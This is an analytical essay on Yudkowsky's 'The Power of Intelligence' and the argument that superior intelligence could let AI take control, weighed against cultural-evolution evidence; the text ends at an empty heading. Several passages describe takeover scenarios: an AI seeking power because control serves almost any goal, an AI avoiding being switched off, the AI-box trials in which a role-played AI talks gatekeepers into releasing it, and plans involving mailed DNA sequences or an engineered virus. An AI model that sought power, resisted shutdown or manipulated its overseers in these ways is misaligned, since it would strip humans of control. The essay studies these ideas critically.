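# Yudkowsky's "The Power of Intelligence" and the case that intelligence is decisive

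## What does "The Power of Intelligence" argue?

In his 2007 essay "The Power of Intelligence", Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the human brain is among the most powerful things known, and that people miss this because the word "intelligence" makes them think of book learning. The essay takes about four minutes to read and contains no data. People who regard advanced AI as dangerous still use it, and it is the script of a 2023 animated film.

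Yudkowsky, born in 1979, is an American writer and AI researcher who founded the discussion forum LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which predicts that everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI.

### Date and versions

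The essay's exact date is uncertain. LessWrong's archive dates it 1 January 2007, but LessWrong opened only in February 2009, so someone must have added the date later. Three of Yudkowsky's other early essays there are dated 1 January of 2003, 2005 and 2006, so the day looks like a placeholder used when only the year was known. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, as MIRI was then called, first published the essay. KurzweilAI's *Singularity Institute Blog Launched* (2007) reported the start of the institute's blog on 28 May of that year, so if the essay first ran there, it cannot have appeared in January. The year is reliable, since the copy on Yudkowsky's own website has a 2007 copyright notice.

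The essay's wording has changed slightly since 2007. In the copy of *The Power of Intelligence* on MIRI's site, investors ask how the "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" would make money from a true AI. The institute kept its old name until January 2013, according to Rob Bensinger in *Minds*, so an editor must have updated the line. The same copy refers to "the Singularity", a loose term for the point at which technology produces minds smarter than human ones. LessWrong's version instead uses "intelligence explosion", a scenario in which an AI improves very fast because each redesign of itself makes it better at redesigning itself. Bensinger explains that Yudkowsky came to prefer this older term, from the statistician I. J. Good, because it distinguished his views from other forecasts such as Ray Kurzweil's. Neither edit changes the argument. The essay also appears as an interlude in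 *The Machine in the Ghost*, the third book of his collected essays, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*.

### The animal that no expert would have backed

Yudkowsky begins by describing the brain as three pounds of wet grey tissue that people would step around if they saw it in the street. Aristotle thought the brain cooled the blood. Yudkowsky calls it "some of the most powerful stuff in the known universe" but adds that it does not look dangerous.

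The essay then goes back five million years, to an arms race that no species is winning. Predators have teeth and claws, and their prey have evolved shells, horns, venom and camouflage. For each defence, some other species evolves a counter, such as a way to crack the shell or a tolerance for the poison. Every species keeps to its own niche. Then early humans, the "Squishy Things", arrive with no armour, claws or venom.

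"The Power of Intelligence" imagines an expert who has watched life for eons and explains why humans, the "Squishy Things", will never amount to much. The expert argues that they cannot cut stone because that takes steel, which they cannot excrete or find lying about as blades, and their bodies cannot get hot enough to melt metal. Altering DNA would be even harder because their fingers are far too big. A year lasts about 6 × 10⁵⁰ Planck intervals (a Planck interval is a unit of time far too short to measure), and in the expert's experience nothing ever happens in fewer than about 6 × 10⁵⁶, or a million years. The expert therefore concludes that the species will need at least ten million years to evolve flight and cross continents by air.

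The expert's premises about the body are true, but one premise is false, since people cut stone with stone tools long before they had steel. The expert's larger mistake is to consider only what a body can do directly, when people reached steel through a series of steps involving fire, ore and furnaces. The expert makes a related mistake about timing by assuming that a species gains new abilities only as fast as its genes change.

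Philosophers would call this story an intuition pump, a story built to make a conclusion feel plausible rather than prove it. It works partly because the reader knows the ending. An observer who dismissed every soft, unarmed animal would have been right about nearly all of them, including slugs and earthworms. So the story shows that a confident argument from bodily limits can fail badly, but not how often such arguments fail.

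Yudkowsky turns to AI only at this point, in a single sentence that asks the reader to explain again why an AI on the Internet could do nothing interesting until a programmer built it a robot body. He implies that the doubter is reasoning like the expert on the savanna, who took missing limbs to mean missing abilities. The parallel is imperfect, since the Squishy Things had fingers, however weak, and a program has none. But a program does have access to people and companies that can do physical work. The essay doesn't describe how an AI might use them, but Yudkowsky sketched one way in a talk the same year, the *5-Minute Singularity Intro*. In the talk, a hypothetical AI works out how proteins fold and e-mails a DNA sequence to an online laboratory. The proteins come back by courier and assemble themselves into a tiny machine that builds further machines. He presented this as an illustration,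 and every step would need its own defence.

### The first error: hearing the word too narrowly

Yudkowsky attributes the doubters' skepticism to how they understand the word "intelligence". The first thing a person thinks of on hearing it, he says, often determines how they react to the idea of smarter-than-human AI. Many people think of "booksmarts" and picture a chess grandmaster who cannot get a date, or a professor who would be helpless outside a university. This narrow sense covers skill at abstract, scientific or technical problems. Yudkowsky means something much broader, a power "to search paths through the great web of causality" and find a way to what had seemed impossible. In this sense, intelligence is whatever minds do that lets them predict events and steer them toward goals, including social skill and creativity.

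Yudkowsky applies the broad sense of intelligence to three common retorts. One is that professional success takes more than intelligence, and he answers that people say this as if charisma sat in the kidneys. That answer is incomplete, because fear and thirst also depend on the brain and nobody counts them as intelligence. Charisma would count as part of intelligence if it works by reading other people and moving them toward an end, which is at least plausible. Yudkowsky had already acted on this view in two trials in 2002, when he played an AI locked in a computer and tried, by text chat alone, to talk a volunteer "gatekeeper" into letting it out. Both gatekeepers gave in. He kept the conversations secret and called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

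From here on, "power" means the ability to bring about what one wants in the world, including through other people. If "intelligence" in the broad sense covers everything that helps a person reach goals, the two words start to mean the same thing. Patel (2026) makes this complaint in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*.

The second retort is that intelligence is no match for a gun. Yudkowsky replies that guns did not grow on trees. He is right that intelligence produced guns, but people who make this retort are usually thinking of a clever person without a gun facing a less clever person who has one. The reply does not address that case, because the armed person would still win most fights.

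Third, people ask where an AI would get money. Yudkowsky answers that early humans did not find banknotes in the forest either. People imagined money into existence, and it works among them because they go on believing in it, but a bee will not sell honey for an electronic transfer. This suggests that a new mind could get money too, since money is a product of minds. But a coin or a bank balance is worth something only while others honour it, and the same is true of an office or a legal title. Control that a person has because other people or institutions recognise it is granted power. A newcomer cannot get it by thinking alone, because other people have to go along, whether they are persuaded, paid or deceived.

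Yudkowsky offers "a human being, period" as the model of intelligence, rather than the grandmaster or Dustin Hoffman's character in *Rain Man*. He is contrasting humans with other animals. He made this explicit in the 2007 talk, where he told listeners to think of human beings as opposed to chimpanzees, and again in *My Childhood Role Model* (Yudkowsky, 2008), which draws two scales of intelligence. The everyday scale runs from "village idiot" to Einstein. On the scale he considers relevant to AI, those two are very close together and the chimpanzee is far below, because all human brains share one design. But these distances are between brain designs, and the drawing doesn't measure how much power goes with each step.

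*Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, an online supplement to the 2025 book, repeats the essay's complaint about the word "intelligence". It opens by observing that films and popular culture give people a poor idea of what intelligence is.

### The second error: the blank map

Yudkowsky reports that investors sometimes ask how the institute would commercialise a true AI if it built one. He calls this a framing problem, because the investors assume that markets and firms would carry on as before. He also suspects that the problem goes deeper than a clash of assumptions. People can imagine how they might reach the Moon, cure smallpox or make computers, but they cannot imagine a single ability that does all of these, even though their own intelligence is such an ability.

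Big promises sound worse the more of them there are. A trip to Mars is exciting, but a list that also includes a unified theory of physics, a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis (then an open problem in mathematics), and cures for obesity, cancer, ageing and stupidity "just sounds wrong". Yudkowsky agrees that it should sound wrong, but because the list is too modest. Nobody long ago could have guessed what minds would go on to do, and people now may not know what their real problems are.

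As evidence that intelligence can have such varied effects, Yudkowsky points to what it has already done: "One trick cured smallpox and built airplanes and cultivated wheat and tamed fire". It worked even though scientists do not agree on how. He argues that people who think a feat is impossible because they cannot see how to do it are confusing a state of mind with a state of the world. In his words, "A blank map does not correspond to a blank territory", where the map is a person's knowledge and the territory is what is really there.

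This rule of reasoning is sound, but not knowing how to cure ageing shows neither that a cure is impossible nor that one is possible. The footprints Yudkowsky keeps returning to are independent evidence for the Moon landing, and there is no such evidence yet for the feats of future minds. The rule can therefore remove an objection to those feats without supplying a reason to expect them.

The phrase "one trick" also covers more than it seems to. Thousands of years separate the first wheat fields from the smallpox vaccine, and people developed each by building on what earlier people had learned. Researchers call this buildup of knowledge and technique across generations cumulative culture. It may be a product of the trick or a large part of it, and Yudkowsky does not distinguish between the two.

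Yudkowsky closes by comparing intelligence with electricity. He says intelligence is just as real but far more powerful and more dangerous, and that a generator for it, meaning AI, is "a tiny little bit harder" to build.

### Three claims

Readers can take at least three different claims from all this, and they need different evidence.

1. Intelligence is what gave humans their power over the world.
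2. More intelligence generally brings more power.
3. A large enough lead in intelligence settles a conflict even against an opponent with far more resources.

Yudkowsky states claim 1 outright, both in the sentence about the one trick and in the line that "a real power" put the footprints on the Moon. He supports it mostly by elimination, listing what early humans lacked, from venom to iron, and leaving the brain as the only thing that could account for the result. An argument by elimination is only as good as its list, and his omits group living and teaching and mentions hands only in a joke about weak fingers.

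Yudkowsky suggests Claim 2 when he says that people fail in imagination when they think intelligence "good for so little", and when he promises that someone who understood this power deeply enough could create and shape it. But the essay compares only animals with human intelligence and animals without it. That comparison is equally consistent with power rising steadily with intelligence and with a threshold beyond which further intelligence adds little. In the talk from the same year, he says that anyone without human intelligence is "not even in the game", which fits the threshold reading better. He also goes beyond the essay in the talk, arguing that even a small improvement in intelligence could set off an accelerating series of improvements.

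The essay gives no argument for claim 3, that intelligence is decisive, meaning that it is enough to settle who controls the outcome whatever the other side's starting advantages. Intelligence could be "some of the most powerful stuff" known and still lose to an opponent with enough soldiers or money. Yudkowsky comes closest to an argument in his account of the arms race, where he says there was no ultimate weapon and no reason to think one possible, then introduces the Squishy Things in the next line. A reader will naturally conclude that intelligence was the ultimate weapon. But he doesn't go on to describe a contest in which a smarter side with few resources beats a duller side with many, and the animals that humans overtook had no factories or armies either. A fairer test would need an opponent who starts well ahead, as in chess played at material odds, where the stronger player begins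 without one or more pieces.

The difference matters most for superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's introduction to the subject, uses a stricter definition: AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic and military ones. An AI that meets this definition is already ahead in the abilities that win conflicts. The definition doesn't settle the open question of whether a lead in thinking alone would give an AI those abilities.

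The essay also doesn't explain why a powerful mind would do harm. Yudkowsky calls intelligence dangerous, but the feats he lists are mostly cures and discoveries, and he says nothing about what an AI would want. He leaves out two ideas that address this, the orthogonality thesis (the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal) and alignment (the work of making an AI's goals match what its makers or humanity want). In the 2007 talk, he did ask whether an AI with advanced technology would feed the hungry, heal the sick or instantly wipe out the human species, and he answered that it probably depends on how the particular AI is made.

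## How is the essay used in the case that advanced AI is dangerous?

People who warn about advanced AI use "The Power of Intelligence" to support the first step of a longer argument. The simplest form of that argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Intelligence gives power over the world.
2. People can build AI that greatly exceeds human intelligence.
3. Such an AI's goals may not be ours.
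4. So it could take control of the world from us.

The essay supports only premise 1. In it, Yudkowsky assumes that a true AI is possible and does not discuss its goals. The support for premise 1 is also only partial, because the argument depends on intelligence continuing to bring power above the human level.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that an AI with odd goals would seek control, but such an AI might have no interest in control. The usual answer is that control helps with almost any goal. An AI that wants only to prove theorems can prove more of them with more computers, and it can't prove any if someone switches it off.

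### Turning the knobs

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term "intuition pump", originally as a criticism of John Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following written rules. Searle wanted readers to conclude that a computer running a program understands nothing either. Dennett said of intuition pumps in general, in Brockman's *Chapter 10 "Intuition Pumps"* (1996), "They're not arguments, they're stories". He did not think this made them worthless, and he counted Plato's cave among them.

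Yudkowsky uses the story of the Squishy Things to invite readers to judge people who dismiss AI as harshly as they judge the story's expert, but he doesn't state a general principle that would justify judging both the same way.

*The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* sets out Dennett's test for such a story, which he got from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. The test is to "turn all the knobs", that is, to vary the details and see whether the intuition survives. If a small change to one detail makes the intuition vanish, the intuition probably came from that detail.

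Changing the details of the Squishy Things story changes what it shows. If chimpanzees take their place, the expert is right, even though chimpanzees are clever, so the story needs a particular amount or kind of intelligence. If we count from the arms race of five million years ago, the expert's forecast of at least ten million years before humans fly is wrong by a factor of about two, which is not a ridiculous error. And if the lions had bred the Squishy Things and could have stopped at any point, the human victory would look much less certain. That last version is closer to the situation with AI, which people design and train. All these versions still support the modest lesson that a weak body is a poor reason to dismiss a newcomer.

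### The 2023 film

The YouTube channel Rational Animations made the 2023 film that uses the essay as its script. It lasts a little over seven minutes. In *Introducing Rational Animations*, the channel's co-founder, who posts under the name Writer (2021), said the channel aims to spread ideas about rationality and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

The makers paired the film with an earlier one, *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, and offered the two together as a very basic case for the importance of alignment. The earlier film is a word-for-word reading of another Yudkowsky story, whose characters care only about piling pebbles into heaps of the correct size. The reader can see that the correct sizes are prime numbers, but the characters never work this out. Some of them wrongly assume that any sufficiently clever machine would also build correct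 heaps. Human readers are meant to notice that they make the same assumption about their own values. The story illustrates the orthogonality thesis, which supplies premise 3.

They went further in a comment pinned under the 2023 film, writing that humanity has a high chance of not surviving the creation of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work, unless it solves alignment. They considered even the well-known scenario of an AI that uses up the Earth to make paperclips too optimistic about human control, because nobody knows how to reliably give an AI such a simple goal. In their view, a paperclip company that built a superintelligence would probably get one with a completely different goal.

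None of this is in the essay. The orthogonality thesis doesn't establish it either, because it supports only the "may" in premise 3. To conclude that there is a "high chance" of extinction, the makers also need their claim that developers cannot choose an AI's goals. The comment states that claim without arguing for it, and the film leaves it out.

### A chapter drafted before the essay

Yudkowsky had already discussed power and goals together in a more academic chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. Oxford University Press published the chapter in a collection after the essay came out (Yudkowsky, 2008), but the draft is dated 31 August 2006 (Yudkowsky, 2006). The draft already contains the replies about guns and money, and the "soft pink things" that give other animals no hint of the tanks to come. The essay therefore looks like a popular reworking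 of one section of the chapter.

According to the chapter, people who hear "intelligence" think of Einstein instead of humans in general. Psychologists measure differences between people with a statistic called *g*, which summarises the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Yudkowsky accepts the finding but thinks it draws attention to the wrong gap. He compares *g* to "millimeter height differences among a species of giants".

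Yudkowsky then takes up the familiar contrast between a starving professor with an IQ of 160 and a billionaire chief executive with an IQ of 120. He says that enthusiasm, social skill, education, musical talent and rationality also help people succeed, but that all of them are cognitive, and that chimpanzees do not become chief executives. He concludes that a superintelligence would be far better than people at persuasion and long-range strategy as well as at mathematics. Bismarck, the nineteenth-century statesman, would be a poor model for such a mind, as Einstein is, because all humans are close together on Yudkowsky's wider scale of intelligence.

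Education is an awkward item on that list because, although it ends up in the brain, even a person with an excellent brain would not have it without teachers.

The chapter supplies an argument about goals that the essay lacks. Yudkowsky describes a vast space of possible minds in which all humans occupy one tiny circle, and says that any two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. He thinks disaster could happen by accident if researchers build a working AI without understanding it and wrongly believe that it will be friendly. He says their ignorance alone would not be fatal if they knew they were ignorant.

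### Carlsmith's more careful version

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, restated the case in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) in a form that depends much less on the essay's view of intelligence. He starts from the same observation that humans control their surroundings on a scale no other species approaches, citing Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and a Utah copper mine. He says something about human minds seems central to this, but that people use their abilities "in the context of the culture and technology we inherit and create", and that the resulting power is collective. He also lists cooperation as one of those abilities.

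He calls these abilities "intelligence" but says that very little depends on the term. Readers who dislike it may substitute "cognitive abilities like planning, learning, communicating." He does not use it to mean a general talent for achieving objectives. He avoids Patel's complaint about treating intelligence and power as the same thing, because his definition leaves open whether better planning and learning would bring more power.

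Carlsmith supports premise 2 by pointing to the brain's physical limits. The brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can run at two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster. This speed difference doesn't translate directly into better thinking, but it makes it hard to believe that the human brain is near the limit of what is possible.

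Carlsmith is less convinced by the comparison with other animals. Some writers argue that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are smarter, so humans should hesitate to build something smarter still. He finds this "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much smarter than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. More importantly, chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of the process that produces AI.

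His main argument has six steps, each conditional on the ones before:

1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand what power would do for them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, engineering, military strategy and persuasion.
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy.
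4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. The problem grows until humanity has permanently lost control.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the chance that all six steps are true at about 5 per cent in 2021 and raised it to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. Yudkowsky's essay is relevant mostly to the background of this argument. It gives some reason to take the fifth step seriously, but none to think that the third is true. Carlsmith's first step also specifies which skills bring power, so he doesn't have to show that intelligence in general does.

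### Mistakes that nobody can predict

Chapter 1 of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is titled "Humanity's Special Power". According to the book's *Resources for Chapter 1*, it covers what intelligence is, whether machines can become smarter than humans, and whether there is a practical limit on how smart anything can get. The book's online supplement adds what Yudkowsky and Soares call relative efficiency, an idea missing from the 2007 essay. It holds that a much stronger mind still makes mistakes, but a weaker one cannot predict what they will be.

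The first example is share prices. Someone's uncle decides to buy Nintendo stock because he loved Super Mario Bros., but the people selling him a share at $14.81 have heard of the game too. If nobody in finance had heard of it and the stock stood at one dollar, the first fund to discover the game would rush to buy, pushing the price up until the discovery offered no further profit. The price may still turn out to be wrong next week, but the uncle has no way of knowing whether it is too high or too low.

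Their other example is a visit from aliens whose science is thousands of years ahead of ours, and who estimate the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. The aliens are not omniscient, so their estimate will be off. But it would be silly to expect them to guess 10 per cent too low because they had forgotten how light hydrogen atoms are. They have already made any correction that a human can think of. If their estimate is *a* and the true number is *x*, a human's expected value for the error *x* − *a* is zero, however large the error really is.

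Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish epistemic efficiency, which concerns predictions, from instrumental efficiency, which concerns choosing actions. When Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, makes a move that looks like a blunder to an amateur, the amateur should doubt their own analysis. The chess program Stockfish can find real errors in Carlsen's play, so he is efficient relative to the amateur but not relative to Stockfish. Efficiency requires a large gap in skill, because a player will sometimes correctly spot a blunder by someone only moderately better.

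This matters for the last step of the AI-risk argument because many people expect to spot the flaw in a hostile AI's plan. Yudkowsky and Soares blame films for that expectation. In *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, an AI presented as brilliant tries to exterminate humanity by lifting a city into the sky and dropping it. In December 2024, Yudkowsky and Soares asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether Ultron had better options, and it promptly listed several, including an engineered virus. An AI that is efficient relative to humans would already have rejected any plan whose weakness humans could foresee.

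This idea of efficiency is sound as a definition, but it doesn't show that an AI would be efficient in every domain that matters in a conflict. An efficient player can also lose. Carlsen with only a king left would lose to a competent club player, even if the club player couldn't improve on any of his moves. The stock market is also an odd model for a dangerous mind. It predicts prices better than almost anyone, but it has no goals, and its accuracy comes from a crowd of traders who profit from correcting one another. Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that efficiency can have gaps, since friends of theirs made good money by foreseeing how COVID lockdowns would affect share prices.

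### Is there a single scale?

All these versions assume that one mind can be smarter than another. A common objection is that minds have different strengths and can't be ranked on a single scale, so it makes no sense to talk of an AI far "above" humans. Yudkowsky answered this objection in *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (November 2025), a long parable about chess.

Mr. Humman, a small-town chess player, believes that he has reached the "top tier", where everyone is better at some things and worse at others. He gives himself a 40 per cent chance against a visiting International Master. A young woman called Tessa points out what rating this implies. Under the Elo system, which rates players by their results, someone rated *d* points below an opponent should score about 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) points per game, with a draw counting as half. A 40 per cent score means a gap of about 70 points,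 so against a master rated 2400 Humman would need a rating of about 2330, far above his own. The master beats him while playing two other games and editing an essay. Humman then proposes that they team up to cover each other's weaknesses.

Tessa accepts that skill has many parts. She imagines comparing two players' likely moves in every possible position and drawing an arrow towards the player with the better move. The arrows won't all point the same way, but if nine in ten do, a single number will predict the results quite well. She also argues that the objection proves too much, since it would equally show that no human is smarter than a squirrel. And a strong player's weaknesses help only an opponent good enough to find and exploit them.

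A commenter on *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* thought this too quick. Styles of play can beat one another in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors, so that no ranking captures them. The commenter cited *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), in which Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind suggest that games have levels of skill with many such circles at each level, and that the circles become fewer towards the top. Mixed strengths would then matter less as play approaches perfection. Another commenter expected more mixed match-ups among the very best human players, because they are so nearly equal that style decides the result. The two views are compatible, since the best humans are still well short of perfect play. In both views, style matters most between near equals, whereas the AI-risk argument concerns opponents who are far apart in skill.

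Chess favors Yudkowsky's argument, and he has the master admit this by telling Humman that there must be many things Humman could teach him, but not in chess, which is a smaller world than the Earth and one where a player can be "just better". Outside chess, Tessa has to rely on advantages she expects a superintelligence to have, such as reading the whole scientific literature in an hour or splitting into a thousand copies that share their memories. She also doubts that an AI would have to beat every human at every mental contest to take over the world. This reply is stronger than the ranking argument because it holds even if the AI has weaknesses, as long as its strengths are the ones that bring control.

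## Was it intelligence that made humans powerful?

Claim 1, that intelligence gave humans their power over the world, is about history, so researchers can test it with evidence from archaeology, anthropology and psychology. The main rival explanation, cumulative culture, is that people are powerful because they inherit knowledge and techniques that none of them could have worked out alone.

### The power came late

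The writer David Chapman argues that the timing counts against claim 1. He says humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Technologies that made a large difference began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution. The leap in power that began with the industrial revolution almost certainly did not come from better brains either.

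Chapman puts the change too late. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) reports that people left Africa 50,000 to 60,000 years ago, had reached Australia by 45,000 years ago and were living beside the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago. Chimpanzees have never left tropical Africa. But the rest of his objection holds, because Boyd and colleagues think these migrants adapted mainly through culture, such as tailored clothing, with local genetic change playing a fairly small part.

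A brain that stays the same cannot explain why human power grew when it did, but it could explain why power grew at all if it sets how fast knowledge builds up. Suppose a people's stock of useful techniques grows by 0.01 per cent a year. The stock takes almost 7,000 years to double, so nobody would notice progress in a lifetime. After 200,000 years it is about 485 million times its original size, and half of that growth has come in the last 7,000 years. Real growth was never so steady, but slow compounding would make humans powerful only late in their history, even if their brains never changed.

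### How culture accumulates

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, is a leading proponent of the cultural explanation. Henrich (2023) writes in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* that each generation selects, filters and recombines what it learns from the one before. He calls a population that does this a "collective brain". Larger and better-connected populations accumulate knowledge faster and can sustain more complex technology.

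The people involved need not understand why their methods work. Traditional cooks in the Americas add wood ash to maize meal, which releases niacin and so prevents pellagra, a dangerous deficiency disease. When researchers asked why they did it, the cooks said it was just their custom. Boyd and colleagues describe how a bow could improve similarly. A hunter sees that his uncle's bow shoots farther and copies its thickness, its taper and the way the sinew is plaited. Only the plaiting makes a difference, but by copying all three he gets the better bow without needing to know that.

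John Tooby, Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker developed the rival theory closest to Yudkowsky's essay, the "cognitive niche". They argue that people reason about cause and effect to invent tools, traps and poisons as they need them, and that many others can then learn each discovery without repeating the work behind it.

Boyd and colleagues reply that, in mathematical models of evolution, copiers do better than people who learn for themselves while copiers are rare, because they get the same knowledge with less effort. As copying spreads, more people copy other copiers, and their information is more often out of date or learned in a different place. Copying keeps spreading until it has no advantage left, and by then the population does no better on average than if nobody copied. So saving effort on learning cannot by itself explain human success. Copying must also improve the population's knowledge,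 which it can do if people copy the most successful, add small improvements, or rely on others only when their own evidence is poor.

### The Franklin expedition

Henrich and his colleagues support their account with cases of explorers stranded where local people were living well. The best known is Sir John Franklin's search for the Northwest Passage. He sailed from Britain in 1845 with two ships and 129 men, according to *View from Alaska highlights indigenous contribution to Arctic discovery* (2018). Boyd and colleagues call his expedition the best equipped in the history of British polar exploration, with a large library and food for three years.

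Ice trapped the ships off King William Island, in what is now northern Canada, in 1846. Searchers later found a note there, described by National Geographic, recording that the crew abandoned the ships in April 1848, after 24 men had died. The rest set out on foot, and all died. Boyd and colleagues blame starvation and scurvy, perhaps made worse by lead from tinned food, though National Geographic's *DNA reveals 4 lost men from the doomed Franklin polar expedition* reports that researchers doubt lead played a major role.

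The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived on the island for almost a thousand years. Its main harbour has a name that means "lots of fat". To live there, they needed a long list of techniques:

- They made winter clothes from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, and sewed waterproof boots with a special double stitch.
- They built snow houses about three metres high with long entrance tunnels, which could stay at 10 to 20°C inside.
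- With no trees to burn, they heated and lit the houses with stone lamps that burned seal fat through a moss wick.
- They hunted seals at breathing holes in the ice. A hunter smelled the hole to check that a seal still used it, felt out its shape with a curved piece of antler, and hung a bit of down over the opening. He then stood still, sometimes for hours, until the down moved and he could strike.

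Franklin's men had the same kind of brains as the Netsilik and about two years to use them, yet they did not work these things out. But the comparison is imperfect, because about 105 men were still alive when they left the ships, and the Inuit of this region lived in small groups because the land is poor. It might not have fed the crew even if they had known how to hunt. A harsh climate doesn't explain every such case, though. In 1854, Henrich writes, 27 American frontiersmen under Isaac Strain got lost in the Panamanian rainforest, where the local Cuna people and several species of monkey were doing well. Strain's men could not replace a broken fishhook, and they poisoned themselves with unfamiliar plants and animals. Six died before a British party with Cuna guides rescued the rest.

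Better evidence comes from a people who lost some of their technology. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older, more knowledgeable members of the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland. The survivors remembered kayaks, fishing spears, and bows and arrows, but could not make them. Although fish were plentiful, they went without these tools for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived around 1862 and reintroduced them. Only the group's knowledge had changed, since the people, the place and the brains were the same before and after the loss.

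Starting in 1903, the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on King William Island. He sought out the Netsilik, who taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage sled dogs, and his crew survived. Boyd and colleagues use his experience to show how much local knowledge matters. It also shows that a capable learner with willing teachers can pick up in two years what took others centuries to develop.

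### Toddlers, chimpanzees and orangutans

If humans succeed because they learn from one another, very young children should already be unusually good at learning from others, but not especially good at other mental tasks. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this on 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Each did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in total, spread over several days. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward and judging which of two amounts was larger. The social tasks included following a person's gaze and solving a simple but unobvious problem after watching someone else solve it.

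| Percentage correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **Social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Reading others' minds | 65 | 40 | 36 |

The children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, but the children scored about twice as high on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have a special talent for taking part in a culture, which helps them develop their other abilities. They found no support for the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence.

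About two-thirds of the social gap between children and chimpanzees comes from the social learning tasks, which gave each participant only three trials. The two groups tied on causality overall, but chimpanzees did far better at using a stick to reach a reward (74 per cent against 23), while children did better on the other three causality tasks, which required a judgement before acting. Herrmann and colleagues accept that the distinctive human skill might therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That is much closer to Yudkowsky's broad sense of intelligence.

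Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, dispute the fairness of the comparison because the apes and children differed in testing environment, relevant experience, recruitment, procedure and age. The apes sat behind mesh and had grown up in sanctuaries or a care centre, whereas the children had spent their lives among people who point at things. In an earlier experiment on pointing, two apes raised by people in human surroundings did about as well as the children. A general handicap such as the mesh should also have lowered the apes' scores on the physical tests, but the chimpanzees scored as well as the children on those. A lack of practice with human gestures, however, would lower only the social scores.

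Later tests raise a different problem, which is that these tasks may not distinguish well between species. According to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, bonobos performed similarly to the other apes, but so did ravens. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, tested 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised that they scored much like apes. If the tasks can barely distinguish a baboon from a chimpanzee, a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers is weak evidence that their physical reasoning is equal.

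*Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* (Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart, 2020) reports that chimpanzees who repeated 13 of the tasks two years later scored about the same overall, so the results are fairly stable. But Schubiger and colleagues think researchers still need to check that several common primate tests measure what they are supposed to. They also cite evidence that primate species with larger brains tend to do better on a wide range of problems, which suggests that general ability increased in the lineage that led to humans. The experiment therefore supports the view that human children are exceptional social learners, but it does not rule out that they also have a general advantage.

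Culture is not unique to humans either. Kalan and Tennie (2026), in *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, write that researchers now largely agree that all the great apes have cultures, but still argue about how human culture differs. Boyd and colleagues argue that human culture differs because it accumulates. In 2011 they knew of no convincing case of other animals gradually building up a complex technique that no individual could have learned alone.

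### Tools and the people who use them

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to transform society over decades, as earlier technologies did, make a similar argument about AI. In their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they argue that analysts should focus on power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, instead of intelligence, and ask how technology has changed humanity's power. They think human intelligence is special partly because people can use tools. They consider AI one more tool, so they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people using it.

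Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* list three kinds of limit on human performance. People fall short at chess because they cannot compute enough, writing has intrinsic limits, and medical research is limited by missing knowledge. He and Kapoor hold that most tasks are unlike chess, so extra computing power would not put an AI far ahead of people.

This is a good account of where human power has come from so far. As a forecast, it assumes people will keep directing the AI they work with. A bow needs an archer, but an AI that can plan and act can use tools itself, including other AI systems. If its goals conflict with its users' goals, they cannot count on its help.

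### Replies on behalf of the essay

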